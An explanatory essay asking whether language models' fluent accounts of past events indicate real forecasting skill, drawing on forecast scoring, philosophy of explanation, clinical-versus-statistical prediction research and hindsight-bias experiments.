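# Whether explanatory fluency in language models predicts real forecasting ability

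## Explaining the past and forecasting the future: terms and measures

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People ask them why a company failed or a government fell, and what a competitor or a market will do next. Their accounts of the past usually read well, because they name causes, put them in order and make the outcome seem understandable. Researchers can settle part of the question of whether this skill is evidence of forecasting ability by scoring forecasts. The rest of the question is philosophical, and the literature on it is older than language models.

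Explanatory fluency means skill at producing accounts of events that readers find plausible, coherent and detailed. To measure it, a researcher collects accounts of the same events from several sources, removes the names and has readers rate them. The accounts don't have to be true to rate well. Forecasting ability means the accuracy of stated probabilities or rankings for events whose outcome the forecaster could not have known. Researchers measure it by comparing recorded forecasts with the eventual outcomes. Because the two measurements are independent, a source can do well on one and poorly on the other. For example, a weather formula may forecast rain well without explaining anything, and a good historian may be poor at predicting next year's events. Both skills are involved in writing a rationale, which is the set of reasons a forecaster gives with a forecast.

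### Three comparisons

The idea that good explainers make good forecasters covers several claims, and each needs its own test.

In a between-model comparison, a researcher checks whether models that explain better also forecast better. For example, ten models might each explain the same twenty past elections. Readers would rate the explanations, and each model would then forecast the next twenty elections. The result can help people choose which model to use.

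A within-source comparison uses forecasts from one model or one pool of people. Suppose a model makes 200 forecasts and writes a rationale for each. If readers rate the rationales, the researcher can check whether forecasts with higher-rated rationales were more accurate.

A past-to-future comparison measures a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. It does not assess the model's explanations. A researcher might ask the same model 300 questions about events before the cutoff and 300 about events after it, then check whether its accuracy on the first set holds on the second.

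We can infer little about the other comparisons from a positive result in one. Model B may write better explanations than model A and also forecast better, perhaps only because B is larger and had more training. B would then be the better choice. But among B's own forecasts, the quality of a rationale may be unrelated to the accuracy of the forecast. If so, when two of B's forecasts conflict, choosing the better-argued one would be no more reliable than choosing at random.

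### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, after forecasters had argued for more than half a century over how to grade their work. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions, and lower scores are better.

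| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A forecaster who gives 0.7 to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. One who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time, whatever the world does, which makes 0.25 a natural mark for knowing nothing. (Some publications add up the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

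Because the Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the average score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. For an event with a true chance of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21. Stating 0.9 gives 0.25, the same as stating 0.5, so overconfidence can cancel the benefit of what the forecaster knew. No amount of skill can lower the second term, p(1 − p), so a Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were.

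Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 0.7 a hundred times and about seventy of the events occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A forecaster can be calibrated just by repeating the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases. Suppose 60 of 200 events happen, a base rate of 30%. A forecaster who says 0.3 every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster says 0.9 on 50 questions, of which 45 come true, and 0.1 on the other 150, of which 15 come true. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better (lower) score of 0.09, because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

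*Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, Wilson's teaching slides for meteorologists, distinguishes three tools. The Brier score measures accuracy, and the Brier skill score measures improvement over a reference forecast such as the base rate (here 1 − 0.09/0.21, or 57%). A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting stated probabilities against observed frequencies.

The base rate can be hard to beat. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, cite research on 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were at their most-visited location 70% of the time. Always guessing that location would be right just as often, with no insight into anyone's life, so a sophisticated model with 71% accuracy would have added almost nothing.

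Sometimes a forecaster gives an order instead of probabilities, for example by ranking five films by how much they will earn. Rank correlation then measures how well the forecast order matches the real one, from +1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse. Spearman's version uses S, the sum of the squared differences between each item's forecast rank and its actual rank. For n items, the correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)). If the forecaster swaps the top two films and the bottom two, S is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The measure ignores magnitudes, so a forecaster can order the films perfectly and still be very wrong about what each will earn.

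All these scores measure forecasting ability only if the forecaster did not already know the answer. Douglas (2009), in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, defines prediction by what the predictor knows rather than by when the event happens, so a claim about evidence still buried in the ground counts as a prediction even though the evidence is ancient. On this view, researchers may fairly test a model on past events that it has no knowledge of. That condition is hard to verify when there is more training text than anyone could read. Leakage, meaning knowledge of an outcome that reaches a forecast supposedly made without it, can also happen in other ways. A prospective test, in which the researcher records the forecasts before the outcomes exist, removes that doubt, but the researcher must wait for the outcomes to score them.

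### Is an explanation a forecast made late?

The classic argument for treating explanation as a sign of predictive power is that the two have the same logical structure and differ only in timing. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) analysed an explanation as a deduction of the event's description from general laws and statements of the conditions beforehand. For example, when a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the mercury first dips, then climbs. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury; then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass does. Anyone who knew the relevant laws and conditions before the plunge could have deduced the dip. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore considered the difference between explaining and predicting to be only "of a pragmatic character", depending on whether one already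 knows that the event has occurred. They concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises, taken into account in time, could have served to predict the event. Philosophers later called this the symmetry thesis.

If it holds, a model that explains well should need little more to forecast well. But Hempel and Oppenheim saw that many everyday explanations fall short of their standard. People say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, yet nobody could have predicted the accident from that fact alone, since many cars with burst tyres stay upright. Their economic example is closer to what people ask of language models. In the fall of 1946, cotton prices dropped so sharply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago temporarily suspended trading. Newspapers attributed the drop to a large speculator in New Orleans who feared his holdings were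 too big and began to sell, which led smaller speculators to panic and sell too. The story is coherent and may well be true, but it relies on unstated regularities about supply, demand and frightened investors. Hempel and Oppenheim remarked that nobody could yet formulate these regularities precisely enough.

Their thesis thus gives weaker support than it first seems to for inferring forecasting ability from fluent explanations. It links forecasting to *adequate* explanations, which have true premises and laws strong enough to yield the event. Readers who rate an explanation for plausibility and detail are not checking whether it meets either condition.

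Michael Scriven attacked the thesis itself in 1959, arguing that people can often explain what they could not have predicted. His best-known example is paresis, a brain disease that only syphilis causes and that few syphilis patients develop. When a patient has paresis, the earlier syphilis explains it, but before it appeared, the sound forecast was that the patient would not develop it. If, say, five in a hundred syphilis patients develop paresis, then inferring syphilis from paresis is always right, while predicting paresis from syphilis is right one time in twenty. Scriven considered evolutionary biology a whole science of this kind, whose purpose is to explain rather than predict.

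Defenders of symmetry replied that syphilis on its own does not explain the paresis, just as buying a sweepstake ticket is necessary for winning but does not explain why a particular ticket holder won. The reply is fair, but it saves the thesis by narrowing the meaning of "explanation", which excludes most of what people write about failed companies and lost elections.

Douglas recounts that another critic, Norwood Russell Hanson, pointed to quantum mechanics, where physicists can explain single events that, according to the theory, they cannot predict. Israel Scheffler noted that successful predictions can come without adequate explanations. A falling barometer, the stock example, is a good sign of rain but a poor explanation of it. By the late 1960s most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis. Douglas does not want to revive it but thinks they retreated too far, and proposes judging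 the strength of an explanation by the new, testable predictions that people can generate from it. By that standard, an explanation's persuasiveness is no substitute for the predictions it yields.

### Fitting known data and predicting new data

The related debate over accommodation and prediction bears even more directly on language models, because a model's training data often describes the outcome the model is explaining. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives the current definitions. A hypothesis accommodates data if it fits them because someone designed it to, and it predicts data if it fits them without such a design. Karl Popper complained that adherents of psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history could adjust these theories after the fact to explain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*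 (2018) traces a line of thought from this complaint to the extreme view that a theory gets no support from facts it was built to fit.

That view is too strong. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, points to someone who measures a kitchen table with a ruler. The claim about the table's length comes straight from the reading, and the reading is still excellent evidence for it. What matters for Mayo is whether the test was severe, meaning that so good a fit would have been very improbable if the claim were false. The ruler passes. A researcher who searches through dozens of infant experiences and dozens of adult traits, and then reports the strongest correlations, does not, since some strong correlations would turn up by chance. A writer who knows how an event came out, and who has a thousand earlier circumstances to choose causes from, looks more like the researcher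 than like the person with the ruler. (Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a known outcome more foreseeable than it was, makes the choice feel easier than it should.)

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify the danger more precisely as what statisticians call overfitting. Real data contain noise, which is accidental variation that will not repeat, and a theory that fits the data too closely also fits the noise.

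For example, suppose a plant grows two centimetres a week, so its true heights after weeks one to four are 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres. The gardener's measurements are each off by a centimetre and come out as 3, 3, 7 and 7. The best straight line through these points is height = 1 + 1.6 × week. It misses every measurement, two of them by 1.2 centimetres. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers where the line has two, passes through all four points exactly. But for week five, when the true height will be 10 centimetres, the line predicts 9 and the cubic predicts −5.

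Hitchcock and Sober build on a correction that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised. It subtracts k, the number of adjustable parameters in a model, from the logarithm of the probability that the model's best-fitting version gives to the data. The result estimates how accurately the model will predict new data. If the gardener's errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of one centimetre, the line scores −1.6 − 2 = −3.6 and the cubic scores 0 − 4 = −4, leaving out a constant that both share. The line scores slightly higher even though it fits the data worse.

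Their example has two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor built her theory on the first part and then accurately predicted the rest, while Annie Accommodator had all the data before she began. If an outsider can inspect both theories and compute their Akaike scores, Penny's record adds no evidence, because the scores already contain the relevant information. If the outsider knows neither the theories nor how they were built, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and her theory deserves more trust about the next observation. Someone reading a language model's account of a merger is in this second position. Nobody can count the adjustable parameters in three paragraphs of prose, but each extra circumstance added to cover an awkward fact works much like the extra terms in the cubic.

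Patrick Maher illustrates a related point about methods with a thought experiment, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both predict heads for the last toss, but almost everyone would trust the second person more, because 99 correct guesses by luck are so improbable that this person must have some reliable method, while reciting known results takes only a good memory. Marc Lange objected that the contrast fades if the 99 tosses simply alternate between heads and tails, since both people can then see the pattern. So the advantage of prediction varies by case and is largest where the data have no pattern that an outsider could check.

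Some writers dispute that prediction has special value. John Maynard Keynes called its special virtue "altogether imaginary" because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have independent grounds for it, and those grounds support it. Dellsén argues that accommodation has its own merit, since a scientist who fits a hypothesis to existing data is less likely to have doctored the data to suit it. That is a reason to trust the data, but it does not show how well the hypothesis will predict new cases. In machine learning, *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a system fits noisy training data exactly and still does well on new cases. A perfect fit to past data therefore does not prove that a system forecasts badly, but it is only weak evidence that it forecasts well, so the system has to be tested on new cases.

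Shmueli (2010) found in *To Explain or to Predict?* that many disciplines use statistical models almost only for causal explanation and assume that models with high explanatory power also have high predictive power. Hofman and colleagues trace part of this confusion to the word "understanding", which can mean either the feeling of having made sense of something or success in accounting for what is observed. They argue that neither implies the other, but they want social scientists to pursue both. They also warn that some outcomes are largely unpredictable. If luck decides which books sell, even a perfect forecaster can do no better than predict average sales for every book, and any explanation of why a particular book succeeded is limited for the same reason.

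## Clinical judgment against statistical formulas

Decades before anyone built a language model, psychologists tested whether understanding a case well helps people predict its outcome. They compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule or formula turns the facts into a forecast. The term "clinical" comes from psychiatry, but it also covers judgments by admissions officers and bank managers. Clinicians can usually give a coherent account of why a patient relapsed or a parolee reoffended, which a formula does not provide. If skill at explaining cases were a good guide to skill at predicting them, the clinicians should have easily beaten the formulas. However, the researchers scored only the predictions, so most of this evidence relates only indirectly to explanatory fluency.

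*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison back to Illinois in 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 paroled offenders. For each one, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

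In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared how well counsellors and a formula predicted the grades of college freshmen. The formula used two numbers, an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, the results of personality and interest tests, and an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and they also interviewed the student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

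### How often the formula did better

By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the question in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, researchers had made about twenty such comparisons. The formula did as well as the clinicians or better in every one. (Meehl credited one study to the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be faulty and it should have counted as a tie.)

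William Grove and colleagues later collected 136 studies in English, going back to the 1920s, and published their full analysis in 2000. The studies covered medical diagnosis, psychiatric treatment, job training, parole violations, bankruptcies and many other subjects. Each had to report the accuracy of at least one prediction by human judgment and one by a mechanical rule. Grove's team excluded studies in which the two methods were applied to different people, because one method might have had easier cases. They also required both methods to have the same information, or one to have all of the other's information plus more.

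Grove and Meehl counted one method as better only if its advantage was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the two roughly tied in 64. In the full analysis, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

People did about as well as the formula or better in just over half the studies, so the result is less one-sided than its reputation. But they had more information than the formula in most studies and never had less. Experience and training made almost no difference to how well they did. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no subject or profession in common, so they don't point to a field where judgment is reliably better. Grove and Meehl attributed these eight results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information.

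Hiring shows a similar pattern. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of workers and students. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, formulas correlated 0.44 with later job performance and expert judgment 0.28. The experts knew the job and the organisation, and often had information about the applicant that the formula didn't use. Formulas also better predicted promotion (0.42 against 0.36), performance in training (0.31 against 0.16) and grades (0.58 against 0.48). For academic outcomes other than grades, such as finishing a degree, the two were almost equally accurate, at 0.47 and 0.46.

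These averages come from only 17 studies, and some of the formulas might predict less accurately for new applicants, because a formula fitted to one group partly fits chance patterns in that group. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formulas' lead disappeared on two of the five outcomes, though it didn't reverse on either.

### Why formulas do better

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, explains the pattern by separating the choice of relevant facts in a prediction from the task of combining them. Experts know what to look for and whether more of it is a good or a bad sign, but they are poor at combining what they find.

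His clearest illustration is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors recorded specific features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients survived. But when Einhorn combined the recorded features in a regression formula, which weights each feature to best fit the outcomes, the formula did predict survival. The doctors had recorded useful information but lost it when they combined it into a single rating.

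Part of the difficulty is that the facts come in different units. Dawes describes two applicants to graduate school, one with a score of 750 on the entrance exam and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Hardly anyone knows how many exam points a tenth of a grade point is worth. A formula can get round this by measuring each fact as a distance from the average applicant, in units of the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). Suppose we add a third cue, the selectivity of the applicant's college, and make up some plausible averages:

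| Cue | Average | Standard deviation | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam score | 650 | 50 | 750, or +2.0 | 680, or +0.6 |
| Grade average | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.3, or −1.0 | 3.7, or +1.0 |
| College selectivity | 3 | 1 | 3, or 0 | 4, or +1.0 |
| Total, equal weights | | | +1.0 | +2.6 |

B comes out ahead, although a committee would be most likely to remember A's 750. B still leads, 3.2 to 3.0, if the exam counts double, and A moves ahead only if the exam's weight is more than doubled.

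Dawes tried these three cues on 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon. With equal weights, they correlated 0.48 with the ratings that faculty members gave the students later. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19. The committee's figure is shaky, because its rating scale had changed slightly from year to year and only 23 students could go into the comparison. With so few, a true correlation of 0.5 would not be surprising. The committee had also picked the students it rated highly, which leaves less variation for its ratings to predict. One would not want to rest much on this case alone, but other studies gave similar results:

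| What people predicted | People's judgments | Formula copied from each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
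| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes calls a formula "improper" if its weights were not chosen to best fit the outcomes. As an extreme case, he and Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only their direction so that a higher exam score always counted in an applicant's favour. On average, even these formulas predicted better than the people did.

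They work because different weightings of the same cues tend to give similar rankings. For example, if X and Y are unrelated cues on the same scale, 2X + Y and X + 2Y still correlate at 0.80. Fitted weights should be better in principle, but they are unstable when there are few past cases to learn from. Dawes puts the number needed as high as 15 or 20 cases for each cue.

Equal weights are not always the best choice, however. Fitted weights did much better for psychosis and neurosis, where there were 861 cases, and Grove and Meehl also found that weighted formulas outperformed simple sums across their larger collection. Careful formulas can therefore outperform crude ones, but even a crude formula is hard for an unaided person to beat.

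### Formulas copied from the judges

The table's figures for copied formulas come from replacing an expert with a formula that contains only the expert's own habits. Goldberg (1970) tested this on 29 clinical psychologists in *Man Versus Model of Man*. Each had read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Meehl had chosen this task because psychologists believed the diagnosis depended on the pattern among the 11 test scores, which simply adding the scores would miss.

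For each psychologist, Goldberg worked out the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. He then used the resulting formula to rate the patients. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula diagnosed patients more accurately than the psychologist did. Even when he built each formula from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the formulas were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. Any gain is surprising, but the gains were small, with a typical correlation of 0.31 for the formula and 0.28 for the psychologist.

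The explanation is arithmetical. A judge's accuracy, *r*, breaks down like this:

*r* = G × R₁ × R₂ + C × √(1 − R₁²) × √(1 − R₂²)

R₁ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the scores. G is how closely the judge's usual weighting agrees with that best one. R₂ is how consistently the judge applies the usual weighting from one patient to the next. C measures correct insight that no weighted sum could capture. The formula copied from the judge applies the same weights to every patient and includes nothing beyond them, so its accuracy is G × R₁.

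For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and R₁ was 0.46, and their product is the formula's 0.31. Multiplying by consistency, which was 0.77, lowers this to 0.24. C was 0.08, which adds back about 0.05. The total is 0.29, close to the 0.28 that Goldberg observed (his figures are averages over 29 people, so they don't multiply out exactly). The psychologists did see something real that the formula missed, but it added less accuracy than they lost through tiredness, distraction and changes of mind.

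Averaging the judges' ratings also removes those losses. Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, and the average correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, better than the typical psychologist or the typical copied formula. Making a formula from the average didn't help (0.33), because averaging had already cancelled most of the inconsistency while keeping the insight that a formula leaves out.

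One published result seemed to favour human judgment. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average, while formulas modelled on their judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then reanalysed Libby's data, correcting for heavily skewed financial ratios, and found that most of the formulas beat the officers they were modelled on. Dawes, who reports the reanalysis, adds that the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, a rate only nine of the 43 officers exceeded.

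### Confidence and understanding

Some clinicians would say this evidence is irrelevant. The psychologist Robert Holt suggested in 1970 that prediction may not be a very important part of clinical judgment compared with understanding. Dawes agreed that the two are different, but remarked that few people would say understanding gives no ability to predict. Two experiments deal more directly with what happens when people come to feel that they understand a case.

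In 1965 Stuart Oskamp had 32 people, eight of them practising clinical psychologists, read a young man's life story in four instalments. The first gave only a few basic facts, and the later ones covered his childhood, education, army service and life afterwards. After each instalment the readers answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With five options per question, guessing would give 20% accuracy. Accuracy was 26% after the first instalment and 28% after the last, while average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. The experiment shows that people can become much more confident in their judgments of someone while those judgments get hardly any more accurate, but because it used only one life story, it can't show how often extra material is useless.

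Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, went further and gave people meaningless material. They asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade average for a particular semester. The experimenters also gave the interviewers the student's earlier grade average and told them it was the best single predictor. Most interviewers then predicted a second student's grades from background information alone.

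Some interviewers could ask anything they liked, while others could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. In about half of the interviews with restricted questions, the interviewee secretly began answering by a rule after the halfway break. The answer was yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. From then on, answers fitted the interviewer's impression only by chance.

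No interview broke down, even when the answers were random. On a four-point scale, interviewers who got random answers agreed slightly more that the interview had given them valuable information (3.31) than those who got truthful yes-or-no answers (3.00) or had a free conversation (3.12), though the differences were small enough to be chance. Overall, predictions made after an interview correlated 0.31 with the actual grades. Predictions made without an interview correlated 0.61, and using the earlier grade average as the prediction would have given 0.65.

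So the interviews made people worse at the task. Dana and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which irrelevant details lead people to give less weight to a good cue. They attribute the interviewers' confidence to sensemaking, the ability to fit almost any answer into a coherent picture. In their example, a job candidate arrived 25 minutes late and impressed her interviewers with her composure. She had the wrong time and thought she was early. Nobody asked a question that could have revealed this, and the interviewers could just as easily have taken her calm for arrogance.

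The harm from interviews did not recur in a second study, where 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of asking the questions themselves. Their predictions were about equally poor with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26). Both studies used very few interviewees, so one student's unusual semester could change the results substantially. The sensemaking result held up better. When the experimenters revealed that half the recordings contained random answers, 19 of the 32 students who had watched a random interview still thought theirs was genuine. In a third study, 57% of 169 students said they would rather have a random interview than none when predicting someone's grades.

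This comes close to a within-source comparison, although it measures how well people felt they understood rather than how well they explained. In the first study, interviewers who felt they had learned more were not reliably more accurate. In the second, viewers who felt they could infer a lot about the person were less accurate, while those who felt they had obtained valuable information were more accurate. Dana and colleagues found no simple rule that explained these results. Even among people who agreed that the interview had been valuable, predictions correlated only 0.29 with the grades.

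### When a person should overrule the formula

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for leaving room for judgment. Suppose a formula predicts, from years of regular habits, that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we know he broke his leg this morning. It would be silly to stick with the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare. An attentive person can notice many such facts, and a good explanation of a case often depends on one.

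Meehl answered that if clinicians were good at spotting the broken legs that formulas miss, they would be more accurate than the formulas, and they aren't. Suppose a formula for a yes-or-no question is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a clinician may reverse some of its answers. To be more accurate than the formula, the clinician has to be right in more than half of the reversals, even though the formula is wrong in only one case in five. Reversals based on real broken legs easily meet that standard, because everyone can agree that the leg is broken and what follows from it, but reversals based on a feeling that an applicant is somehow special may not.

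Dana and colleagues object that Meehl's answer treats all mistakes as equally bad. A hospital might accept several false alarms to avoid missing one suicide, so a clinician with lower overall accuracy could still be useful. The objection is sound in principle, but in practice, people who can find meaning in random answers will probably also see exceptions to the formula, like Meehl's broken leg, where there are none.

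*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) offers a different defence of judgment, based on the expert's environment. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied the successes of firefighters and nurses, wrote it together to find out where they disagreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the situation is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and experienced fire commanders meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters, like the experts Philip Tetlock followed, do not. An expert's confidence does not show whether the conditions are met.

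Regular surroundings help formulas too, which weakens this defence. Kahneman and Klein themselves noted that formulas can detect weak cues and use them consistently, and that when cues are nearly perfect, formulas avoid the lapses of attention that people have. The case for intuition is strongest when nobody has managed to write down the good cues, or when there would be no time to use them if somebody had. That is true for a fire commander who senses that a floor is about to collapse, but usually not for someone deciding whether to enter a market next year.

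### Is a language model a clinician or a formula?

A language model asked to predict an outcome from a case file plays much the same role as a clinician. It takes in unsorted details, with no fixed weight for each, and returns a prediction with an explanation. It can also explain equally fluently why an applicant succeeded or why the same applicant failed. Unlike a clinician, it doesn't get bored or tired, and it can apply the same instructions to ten thousand files.

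Even with the same instructions, though, a model may not weight the cues the same way each time. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so one file can get different forecasts on different runs. Even without the randomness, a trivial change of wording may shift the answer. Goldberg's method could measure the effect of this inconsistency without using the model's explanations. A researcher could have a model forecast several hundred cases that all list the same cues, and then fit a formula to its forecasts. If the formula predicts the outcomes better than the model does, the model's inconsistency reduces accuracy more than its extra insight improves it. If the formula does worse, the model's forecasts contain useful information that a weighted sum leaves out.

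Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments helped because they differed in training and experience, so many of their mistakes cancelled out. Asking a model the same question many times and averaging its answers should also help by removing random variation, but it won't correct misconceptions common to all the runs, which share the same training.

Language models also get a great deal of feedback in training, but much of it concerns which words come next, which answers people prefer or whether a program runs, so it may not meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition for forecasting. Unless developers also train a model on forecasts and their outcomes, it may have had far more practice at sounding like a good forecaster than at predicting events accurately.

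A formula can have the opposite advantage, because it learns directly from local outcomes. In 2025 Katherine Brown and colleagues found that a statistical method trained on past patients made better predictions from hospital records than OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are now several generations old, and the method, a large set of decision trees, was far more elaborate than adding up three cues, so we can't tell from this result how a current model would do against a simple sum. But it suggests that general knowledge may not make up for missing local data. Where there are few past outcomes to learn from, as when someone ranks new start-ups, a fitted formula loses much of its advantage, but a formula that weights every cue equally can still be used.

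A language model and a formula can also be used together. If Dawes is right that people are better at finding the relevant facts than at combining them, a language model could read the file and score a few cues, and a fixed rule could add up the scores. Psychiatrists' impressions have worked well as inputs to such a rule. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. It combined 30 ratings, some as loose as a judgment about the patient's character in Freudian terms. The scale correctly classified 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff, who made their predictions at a case conference, correctly classified 52%.

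## Hindsight bias: how knowing the outcome changes the explanation

Meehl also helped start the research on hindsight. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Meehl's essay "Why I do not attend case conferences" inspired his doctoral dissertation. Fischhoff wanted to measure how much knowing an outcome changes people's view of what came before it. This matters for almost every explanation of a past event, because the writer usually knows how it ended.

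### The British and the Gurkhas

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the 1814 war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to fighting on plains, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers learned caution only after serious setbacks.

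One group of students read only this passage. Four other groups read an extra sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one. The British actually won, so three of these groups had false information. All the students then judged, in the light of the passage, how probable each outcome had been. With 20 students in each group, the average answers were as follows, in per cent:

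| Outcome the students had read | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace settlement | Stalemate, peace settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 21.3 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| British victory | 57.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 25.7 | 17.0 | 48.0 | 9.9 |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 33.0 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 27.0 |

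Students who believed that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57%, against 34% among students who had read no outcome. Students who read the same passage but believed that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, against 21%. Fischhoff got similar results with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, an outcome seemed more probable to people who thought it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. Still, only about 2% of the people who thought an outcome had happened gave it a probability of 100%.

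The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. In a class of 80 Hebrew-speaking students who judged the same war, those who believed the British had won rated the officers' learning caution after reverses at 5.8, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 among those given no outcome. That makes sense, because the lesson could have been the turning point of a British victory but hardly helps to explain a defeat. Other shifts are harder to understand. Students who thought the British had won rated the difficulty of finding the enemy in the mountains at 5.7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at only 3.7, the reverse of what one would expect.

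### Trying to ignore the outcome

Part of the rise may be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence. Fischhoff imagines someone who knows of four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. That person could sensibly raise the probability from 50% to, say, 60% after hearing of another Gurkha victory, since the Gurkhas have now won three wars out of five. Nobody can work out the right figure for a single war.

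Fischhoff therefore gave 80 other students the same events, each with an outcome, and asked them to answer as if they did not know what had happened. Their answers could be checked against those of students who really didn't know. The students who tried to ignore an outcome still gave it 9.2 points more than the uninformed students had. That is slightly less than the original 10.8 points, but the difference could easily be chance.

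The effect almost vanished in the best-known case, the Gurkha war. There, the students who tried to ignore the outcome came within about one point of the uninformed students on average, while the gap in the other three cases was between 8 and 14 points. Fischhoff saw no apparent reason for the exception other than sampling error. Warning people about the bias may not help much either. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff told people about the bias and instructed them to avoid it, but they still showed it.

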